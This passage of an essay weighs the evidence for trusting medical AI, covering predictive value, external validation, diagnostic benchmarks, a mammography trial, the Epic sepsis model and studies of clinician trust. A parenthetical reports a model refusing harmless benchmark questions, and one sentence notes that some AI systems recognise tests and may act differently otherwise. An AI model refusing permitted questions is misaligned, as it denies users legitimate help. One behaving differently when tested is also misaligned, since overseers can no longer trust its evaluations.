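The general formula, with prevalence $p$, is

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

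The test is right about 9,000 people at each clinic, so its maker could truthfully call it "90% accurate" at both. But a positive result is as likely to be right as wrong at the first clinic, and is nearly always wrong at the second. A program that gave everyone a negative result without examining them would be 99% accurate at the second clinic.

The same thing happens with real tests. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review by Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), includes a study of a blood test that looks for signs of tumours in loose fragments of DNA. The test had a specificity of 99.3% and caught 43.9% of cancers that had not yet spread to distant parts of the body. More than a third of the participants had cancer, because the researchers had recruited people with and without it for comparison. In a group like that, about 97% of positive results would be right. If a health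 service offered the test to a population in which 1% of people had such a cancer, only about 39% of positive results would be right.

Sensitivity can also change from place to place. A specialist hospital sees more large, advanced melanomas than a family doctor does, and those are easier to recognise. A classifier tested only at the hospital may therefore miss a larger share of melanomas at a family doctor's practice than it did in the test.

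### How much a clean record proves

A perfect record on 300 cases, like that of the classifier that caught 300 melanomas in a row, still allows an error rate near 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

which is unlikely but not absurd. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for this, the "rule of three", which is that after $n$ cases without an error the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

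Only melanomas count toward measuring how often melanomas are missed. If one mole in twenty is a melanoma, a clinic has to examine about 6,000 moles to find 300 melanomas.

A system can also have a high overall score and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have dark skin. It might be right about 920 of the 950 lighter-skinned patients (97%) but only 30 of the 50 darker-skinned patients (60%). The overall figure would be correct, but a patient with dark skin could not rely on it.

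Publishing a separate score for each group helps, but scores for small groups are imprecise. If 30 of 50 labels are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. To measure accuracy well for patients with dark skin, researchers would have to seek them out deliberately, because only one in twenty patients chosen at random would have dark skin.

### Doctors and machines on simulated cases

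Some of the strongest diagnostic results so far come from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study used simulated cases to test MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates large language models to work through a case together. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the cases in *SDBench* and make them available to other researchers.

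Each case starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The system asks questions and orders tests, one step at a time, until it gives a final diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, has the full case report and supplies the results. A third, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the correct one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or higher counted as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would have cost, so ordering every test raises a system's recorded cost.

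Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right. Doctors working alone got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the doctors got 47%. A version designed to save money on tests still got 81% of the hard cases right.

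The differences are large, and the comparison on typical cases matters more for ordinary patients. The journal publishes its cases because they are unusual, and a general doctor would usually ask a specialist about them. Still, it would be surprising if emergency doctors were wrong about half of their ordinary patients. Part of the gap may come from the format, because doctors can't see or touch the patient and must rely on text, which is what language models handle best.

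The simulation also leaves out much of the work of diagnosis. Someone had already examined each patient and decided what was worth writing down, whereas real patients forget symptoms, mention them in the wrong order and sometimes hide them. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, which keeps the case going but can't show what the test would have revealed. And since every case ends in a diagnosis, the score doesn't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who is healthy, which matters a great deal when the disease is rare.

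A correct final answer can also hide weakness in the earlier steps. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Doctors use that list to decide what to rule out first. When a patient has chest pain, for example, the doctor needs to consider a heart attack early, even if the cause turns out to be a pulled muscle.

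EconoTimes notes that the study didn't include teams of specialists or measure treatment or what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who see the patients independently. Until such results exist, the evidence supports using the system to suggest diagnoses a doctor has not thought of, but not to decide that a patient needs no further tests.

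### A randomised trial in breast screening

Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers have compared real patients whose care involved AI with others whose care did not. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or a new procedure in which a commercial AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The program also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

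The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has failed to find them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AusDoc's headline is based on this 12% difference. But the uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and AI narrowly passed that test.

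In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44%, and describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results at that time.

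The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it counts only cancers that doctors found at screening or in the interval afterwards. The interval rates and sensitivities imply about 7.9 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.7 without it. Since the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The extra 1.2 per 1,000 must mostly be cancers that would have turned up at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early may save a woman's life, but finding a harmless one leads to treatment she didn't need. It is somewhat reassuring that AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers and not for those that hadn't spread from where they started, which are more often harmless.

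Of every 1,000 women in the AI group, screening found cancer in about 6.4 and raised a false alarm for about 15. So about seven in ten of the women whom radiologists called back did not have cancer, even with a specificity of 98.5%, because the prevalence of cancer was so low.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could let the software clear women by itself. The trial also compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so the result may not apply in the many countries that use only one. But for a screening programme like Sweden's that uses the same software in the same way, this is about as good a record as an opaque system has. Researchers could find out what happened to the women without explaining how the software scored their mammograms.

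Such evidence is still rare. Qi and colleagues list eleven representative studies and trials of AI in cancer care, and none of them is randomised. In one, surgeons used an AI prediction of each colorectal cancer patient's risk to plan their care, and 19.1% of patients had complications above a certain severity, compared with 28.0% under standard care. The AI predictions may have caused this difference, but the hospital could also have improved in other ways, or the two groups of patients could have differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, but only random assignment also accounts for unknown ones.

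### A sepsis alarm that failed outside its maker's data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, sold a model that used those records to give each patient a sepsis risk score every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the area under the curve, a measure on which guessing would score 0.5. Wu and Zhang's network for spotting "criminals" scored 0.954 on the same measure.

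In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. This was an *external validation*, a test on patients and sites other than those used to build the system. The area under the curve was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, so its sensitivity was 33%.
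- It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and about one alarm in eight was right.
- It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not already given antibiotics in good time.

The last figure is the best measure of the model's worth, on which value-based trust depends. The model correctly flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but doctors were already acting in about four in five of those cases. To help the other 183 patients, staff would have had to respond to nearly 7,000 alarms, and people who hear that many false alarms start to ignore them.

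Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A hospital could have lowered the threshold to catch more sepsis, but it would then have had even more false alarms. Tuning the threshold also can't change the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold.

Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, adds that the model was partly circular, since it relied on signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the model on more than 77,000 hospital stays, counting only the scores it gave before doctors showed any sign of treating the patient for sepsis. On those scores it did no better than chance.

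By then Epic had changed the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported, based on company documents, that Epic was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, making the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Kamran and colleagues used records from 2018 to 2020, so their result is about the original version and doesn't show how well the new one works. Since each hospital is supposed to retrain the new version, a good result at one would be only modest evidence of how well it works at another.

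Hackstadt is only half right to blame the failure on the model's being a black box. The original model was a fairly simple statistical formula, and its makers could have read every term in it. It was opaque to the hospitals because Epic kept it secret. Any doctor who had seen antibiotic orders in the list of inputs might have spotted the problem quickly. But the Michigan researchers found the failure without seeing inside the model, by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. The hospitals had lacked an independent test like this, which they could have run years earlier.

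### Shifted data and learned shortcuts

A system's record is a good guide only to similar cases, and the cases can change. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off Epic's model in April 2020 because it was raising so many false alarms. COVID-19 had changed who was in the hospital, while the model had stayed the same.

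Shift can also have less dramatic causes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, starting to treat older patients or changing how its staff record a temperature. Qi and colleagues warn that cancer systems that look strong on the data used to develop them may do worse at other institutions, on other scanners or with other patients. Performance doesn't always fall, and one survival model in their review did worse on new patients when predicting five years ahead but better when predicting one year ahead. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the development data alone.

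A *learned shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial skin classifier on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without the purple marks that surgeons draw on the skin around suspicious moles. The classifier identified 84% of the harmless moles as harmless when they were unmarked, but only 46% when they were marked. When the researchers cropped the marks out of the pictures, the figure rose to 97%. The network had probably learned to associate purple ink with melanoma.

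Shortcuts are dangerous because they make a system look better in ordinary tests. If developers set aside some of their own photographs for testing, doctors will have marked the suspicious moles in those too, and the ink will help the classifier get them right. Alex DeGrave and colleagues found the same problem in systems that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The developers had often taken the positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so the networks could tell them apart by details such as the letters that technicians put at the edge of the picture. The systems looked accurate until the researchers tried them on X-rays from new hospitals.

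External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work at the new site. If dermatologists everywhere mark suspicious moles in ink, a classifier that relies on the ink could pass tests in twenty clinics. It would fail in a clinic that didn't mark moles, or one where patients photographed their moles before seeing a doctor. So the differences between test sites matter, not just the number of sites.

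This is the best practical reason to care about opacity. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to know whether a system will work elsewhere and to help doctors and machines decide well together. On this view, an explanation is useful because it can suggest what might make a system fail. DeGrave and colleagues used explanation software in this way to find out what the X-ray networks depended on. Grote thinks the most promising approach is to build models that people can understand from the start. That would have exposed Epic's use of antibiotic orders, but it is harder to say what such a model would look like for photographs, and a hospital would still have to test it on new patients.

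### Good averages and unreliable answers

Two systems can have the same average accuracy but fail in different ways. One might always be wrong about the same 3% of moles, while the other has a 3% chance of being wrong about any mole each time someone asks. Asking again would catch many of the second system's mistakes but none of the first's.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times,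 or sixteen correct answers in all.

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. By the stricter standard they averaged 86%, and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in the usual score became large ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, but by the stricter standard they scored 92.4% and 63.0%. (A few points of that gap come from Claude refusing to answer harmless questions.)

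Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in sixteen counts as failure. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell completely at random, it would get all sixteen right only

$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. The best models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions it sometimes got right.

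These questions aren't medical, and the researchers chose ones that some model had already failed, so the figures can't be carried over to diagnosis. People also make mistakes on them. When four people each answered one question from every family, all four were right in only 63% of the families. But two findings should worry anyone who wants a language model to read medical images. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with arithmetic and rules. More reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

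The skin classifier always gives the same photograph the same label, but it may give different labels to two photographs of the same mole taken seconds apart in slightly different light. A clinic could test this by photographing each mole five times and counting the classifier as right only if all five labels are correct. If the labels differ, the dermatologist has good reason not to rely on the classifier for that mole, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

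Some AI systems can also recognise when people are testing them and may act differently at other times, so test results are weaker evidence about these systems than about ones that can't recognise a test.

### What record would be enough, and for how long

How good a classifier's record has to be depends on how the clinic uses its labels. The classifier only needs to rank moles reasonably well if the clinic uses it to choose which photographs a dermatologist looks at first, because she will eventually see all of them. It needs a much better record if the clinic uses it to send adults home without a dermatologist looking at the mole.

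For that task, the test should include every patient who comes in over some period, so that nobody can pick the easy cases, and it should cover several clinics with different cameras and habits. The testers should confirm the diagnosis of every mole, including those the classifier labels "benign", through laboratory analysis or by following the patient for long enough. They need enough melanomas on dark skin and on light skin to rule out, for each group, a miss rate the clinic would not accept. Since the alternative is a dermatologist, they should also compare the classifier's misses with those of dermatologists among the same patients. A randomised trial like MASAI would be better, because it would also show how doctors and patients behave once they have the labels.

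Even then, the clinic should try the classifier on its own patients first. For a few months, it can store the labels without showing them to the doctors, then compare them with the eventual diagnoses. Michigan's results show how much a hospital can learn this way about a product that hundreds of others already use. A local test is usually too small to establish a low miss rate by itself, but it can reveal a large fault before anyone acts on the labels.

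If the classifier passes, the dermatologist's trust in it is warranted for ordinary moles on adults like those in the test, photographed with the same equipment, but only while those conditions hold. A software update can in effect produce a new classifier, and the old one's record is then only indirect evidence. The manufacturer can run the new version on the old test photographs overnight, which would catch many faults but not those that appear only with new patients.

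Gradual changes are harder to handle because monitoring takes time to detect them. Suppose that one in 200 "benign" labels is wrong when the clinic starts, and that new cameras raise this to one in 50 without anyone knowing. Each month the clinic labels 900 moles "benign", sends a random 100 of them to the laboratory and sends the other 800 patients home. At the old rate, the laboratory has about a 40% chance of finding a melanoma in a given month, so finding one is no cause for alarm. At the new rate, it still has a 13% chance of finding none. After six months, the laboratory would have found about three melanomas at the old rate and twelve at the new one, a difference that would be hard to miss. But by then the clinic would have sent home about 70 more people with melanoma than it would have with the old cameras. It would do better to stop relying on the old record as soon as it buys the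 new cameras, and to test the classifier with them before any patient depends on the result.

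## What people's trust follows: experiments and interviews

Psychologists can investigate whether the dermatologist would in fact stop relying on the skin classifier when the clinic buys new cameras. Researchers have run experiments and interviewed doctors and patients to learn what makes people trust AI systems. These studies describe people's trust but cannot show that it is warranted, because that depends on evidence about the system.

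Many policies are based on the assumption that people will trust AI more if someone explains it to them. The studies can test this assumption. They can also test whether value-based trust describes how people behave, by checking whether people trust a system more after seeing it produce good results.

### Explanations compared with feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared these two influences on trust directly, in online experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own. The system was right about 79% of the time, better than people on average, and participants earned more if they predicted well.

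Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six groups. Some saw no explanation, some saw a chart of the facts that most affected the system's predictions in general, and some saw a chart of the facts that most affected its prediction for the couple in question. After each prediction, half the groups also learned what had really happened.

The measure of trust was the *weight of advice*:

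$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final prediction} - \text{first prediction}}{\text{AI prediction} - \text{first prediction}}$$

Someone who ignores the AI's prediction scores 0, and someone who adopts it scores 1. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, a person who starts at 25%, sees the AI predict 50%, and moves to 75% scores 2. Someone who moves away from the prediction scores below 0.

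Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores normally vary) in both experiments. Explanations raised it by only 0.09 to 0.15, depending on the experiment and the type of chart. Only one of these four estimates was statistically significant, and that effect did not hold up when the researchers changed a detail of the calculation. They concluded that explanations led to "no robust improvements in trust". But all four estimates were positive, so the results are consistent with a small effect as well as with none.

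Trusting the system more did not make people much better at the task. Feedback clearly reduced their errors only in the first experiment, and explanations did not clearly reduce them in either experiment. Feedback also made people more erratic. The share of answers that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Ahn and colleagues call these overtrust and undertrust. When following the system made one of their predictions worse, people gave it less weight right afterwards, even though it was still the better predictor on average.

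"Overtrust" is a doubtful name for going beyond the AI's prediction, since people's errors kept shrinking until they had moved about twice as far as the AI suggested. This is partly due to how the researchers measured error. If a second date is 70% likely, answering "100%" gives an average error of 30 points, while answering "70%" gives one of 42. The evidence of undertrust is more convincing, because people who moved away from the AI's prediction did worse.

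So results affected trust more than explanations did, as value-based trust would predict. But these participants, unlike the dermatologist, learned the truth immediately and had only a few dollars at stake.

Other studies also suggest that explanations have a small effect on trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

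### Why measures of trust disagree

The weight of advice measures reliance, but not what philosophers think trust involves beyond reliance. Other researchers use questionnaires, count how often people agree with a system, or ask whether people would delegate a task to it. These methods can produce different results for the same person.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, used two of these methods together. They showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They seem to have noticed a problem with the wrong recommendations, since they rated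 them about 0.8 points lower than the right ones, but they still accepted half of them.

Part of the explanation may be that lower trust can still be enough for people to accept advice. Someone who would accept any recommendation they rate 4 or higher for trust will accept both a 4 and a 5. People also accept advice for reasons unrelated to trust. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers who treat a programmer's acceptance of AI-written code as trust, because time pressure and the type of task also affect what people accept. Many programmers say they distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway.

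*I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to a survey about a hypothetical calculator that estimated the risk of a blood clot in the lung. Physicians who understood its output better were more inclined to follow its recommendation, and the researchers who ran the survey took this as a sign of trust. But a physician who has to choose one of two options may follow advice from a tool she thinks untrustworthy. The survey also left out clinical details that might have led physicians to disagree with the calculator.

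Counting agreement can also miss the influence of advice that people change before using. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. One group saw a single treatment recommended by an AI system. If they had always followed it, they would have made the best choice 31.8% of the time, but in fact they did so 56.3% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, they often picked a treatment one step away from it, with slightly more or less of a drug or fluid. A simple count would record this as rejecting the advice. One participant wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", which is useful but is nearly the opposite of no longer checking. (Physicians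 without AI advice made the best choice 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant.)

Willingness to delegate is closer to what Nickel means by giving a system discretion, because people who delegate a decision let the system make it. But an exhausted doctor might delegate to a system she distrusts. Psychologists often use Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Participants in an online experiment about imaginary patients are not very vulnerable, so we may learn little about trust in a real clinic from any of these measures.

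Few researchers use several measures at once, though doing so would help. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research on AI advice for clinicians, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, their decisions and their performance together.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Ferrario and Loi doubted that explanations would increase a doctor's own trust in a system, but argued that explanations could help the doctor notice when the system was wrong. To test this, researchers have to compare how doctors respond to right and wrong advice, with and without explanations.

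The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did this with explanations in ordinary language, which made people slightly more likely to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied something similar with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from a language model called CORA and passages it cited from textbooks, guidelines and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

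| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, no explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Chanda and colleagues, no citation judged supportive | 34.0% | 92.0% |
| Chanda and colleagues, at least one citation judged supportive | 76.9% | 34.8% |

The figures from Chanda and colleagues cover only cases where the advice could have changed the result for better or worse. "Followed right advice" means physicians who were wrong at first switched to CORA's right answer, and "rejected wrong advice" means physicians who were right at first kept their answer when CORA was wrong.

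CORA helped overall, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Considering the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right about 93% of the time when most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and about 66% of the time otherwise. But citations that seemed to support a wrong answer often persuaded physicians, who gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases.

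The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citations supported it. The study therefore doesn't show that the citations caused the switches. A citation offers a reason to think the answer is right, so it is closer to what Babic and colleagues call a justification than to an explanation of how the system works. The results suggest that people can accept a bad justification as easily as a bad explanation.

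An explanation can also raise trust without improving decisions. In a study of 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an AI system pointed out the features that dermatologists look for in a mole. Compared with AI support that gave no explanations, these explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not make the diagnoses more accurate. A manufacturer could therefore use explanations to increase trust in a mediocre classifier.

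Several other experiments have had similarly disappointing results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes another, by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations of skin diagnoses made lay people more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

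Other evidence favors explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a later version of the review, found only five such studies. It reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but that clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were wrong. Explanations may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to use a system than whether to believe a particular output.

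*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, but confusing ones could reduce it or have no effect.

Some doctors rarely change their answers in response to AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. The physicians who used CORA followed its correct advice in 64% of comparable cases. The tasks and systems differed, so these studies don't show how much dermatologists in general rely on AI.

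Telling people how uncertain a system is can make them too cautious. In the trial reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether prescriptions had been filled correctly. Those whose AI system displayed its uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription, even when the system suggested accepting it. Pharmacists who used a black-box system sometimes relied on it too much.

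### Results that doctors fail to learn from

If trust followed results, doctors who saw a system make repeated mistakes would stop believing it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with physicians and an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered.

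The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

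In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the right answer was now 0. The physicians answered 67.6 and 47.2, which means they believed the drug worked and were also influenced by a useless label.

The physicians' choices made the labels look right. In the first experiment, a physician who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the others went without the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician would have had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but would have left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. A clinic that sends home everyone with a "benign" label has the same problem.

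Vinas and colleagues admit that deferring to the AI may have been sensible for physicians who knew nothing else about the disease and had not heard whether anyone had tested the system. Real doctors can also use their medical knowledge. But the experiment does show that people can see results without learning from them. In the speed-dating experiments, people could compare each prediction with what happened to that couple. In this experiment, they had to keep track of four groups of patients over 60 cases, which is closer to how doctors learn about a treatment.

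The nurses and physicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues got simpler feedback, learning after every case whether the AI had been right. It was right less than half the time, but their trust fell by only about half a point on the seven-point scale over the session.

### What doctors and patients say they want

People describe their own trust in terms much closer to value-based trust. In *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023) conducted 40 interviews about a planned AI calculator for people with advanced heart failure. It would predict how long a patient would survive with an implanted pump that helps the heart move blood. They analysed the interviews with 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators, and left out two with caregivers.

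Both physicians and patients mostly wanted to know whether the predictions would be accurate. Some physicians would have accepted about 70% accuracy, while others wanted 90% or more. One physician said it mattered less how the tool produced its predictions, because "if it works well then it works well". A patient was willing to trust the numbers if "these are actual results of what somebody went through".

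They also asked whose results the calculator had learned from. One physician noted that the available data covered only patients who had received a pump, so it could not show what would happen to someone who went without one. Another said that survival at their hospital had risen from 75% to over 90% after the staff changed how they cared for patients, so figures from elsewhere might not apply. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues distinguish information about the data behind a system (*source explainability*) from information about how the system processes that data (*functional explainability*). Participants cared more about the source, and neither group had serious objections to black boxes as such.

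Many of them still wanted to know which facts about a patient had influenced a prediction. The physician who said "if it works well then it works well" also said it would be "hard for me to go against my clinical gut decision" without seeing why the computer disagreed. The two statements are compatible, because a system's good record may be enough for a doctor until she disagrees with a prediction and has to weigh that record against her own knowledge of the patient.

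A later study of HIV clinicians, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, found the same pattern. The clinicians wanted explanations mostly when the system disagreed with them. They expected to use it alongside their own judgement at first, and to trust it more if it proved itself. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 study of Australian critical care clinicians, explanations could at first make a tool seem useful, and later add to what clinicians learned from experience about its usefulness.

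Specialists in rare diseases put more emphasis on trust in people. Hallowell and colleagues interviewed 20 people, mostly geneticists and data scientists, who develop or work with software that suggests a genetic disease from a photograph of the patient's face. The interviewees said clinicians would have to trust the developers and patients would have to trust their clinicians. They also wanted evidence that the tools were accurate and reliable, and most saw them as an aid to diagnosis rather than a replacement for clinicians. Personal trust may be important here partly because these diseases are so rare that a clinic may never see enough cases of one to judge the software by its results.

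These interviews have limits. The heart calculator did not yet exist in usable form, and 17 of the 18 patients already had a pump, so they were discussing a decision they had already made. Most of the rare disease specialists belonged to a consortium that supports such software. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues point out that people may not do what they say they would.

### What 18 experts agreed on

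*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of experts instead of users. Eighteen researchers from fields including medicine, computer science and philosophy met for three days in Lausanne in 2022. They chose five examples of medical AI and a common set of questions, then worked on the examples in small groups and revised a joint paper until everyone approved it.

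They agreed that trust in medical AI is a relationship between two parties that depends on context and changes over time. They recommended asking, in each particular case, where people will use the system, who is involved, what history and beliefs shape their attitudes, what makes the system trustworthy, and what effects trusting it has. They also concluded that communication and good experiences with AI would ultimately matter most for users' trust.

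This is compatible with nearly every theory of trust, because it does not specify what the relationship consists of. The panel included Ferrario, who equates one kind of trust with no longer monitoring a system, and Jongsma, who has defended computational reliabilism, and the experts do not choose between such views. They also leave the role of explanations open. They list accuracy and reliability among the things that make AI trustworthy in people's eyes, but say only that interpretability is "arguably" another. On diagnosis, they say that doctors find it harder to check an output they cannot explain, but cite evidence that doctors may not mind this if the system has been properly validated.

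Their example of diagnostic AI is a system that reads chest X-rays and writes the final report on those it classifies as normal. Radiologists see only the rest. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, so it could safely take over about a third of the normal ones. The hospital decides to trust the system when it installs it, so no radiologist makes that decision for a particular X-ray. This kind of trust depends on how hospitals choose and monitor their systems, so experiments on whether doctors follow advice reveal little about it.

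### What people say and what they do

Both the interviews and the speed-dating experiments indicate that people care more about whether a system works than about how it works. Neither suggests that opacity alone puts many people off.

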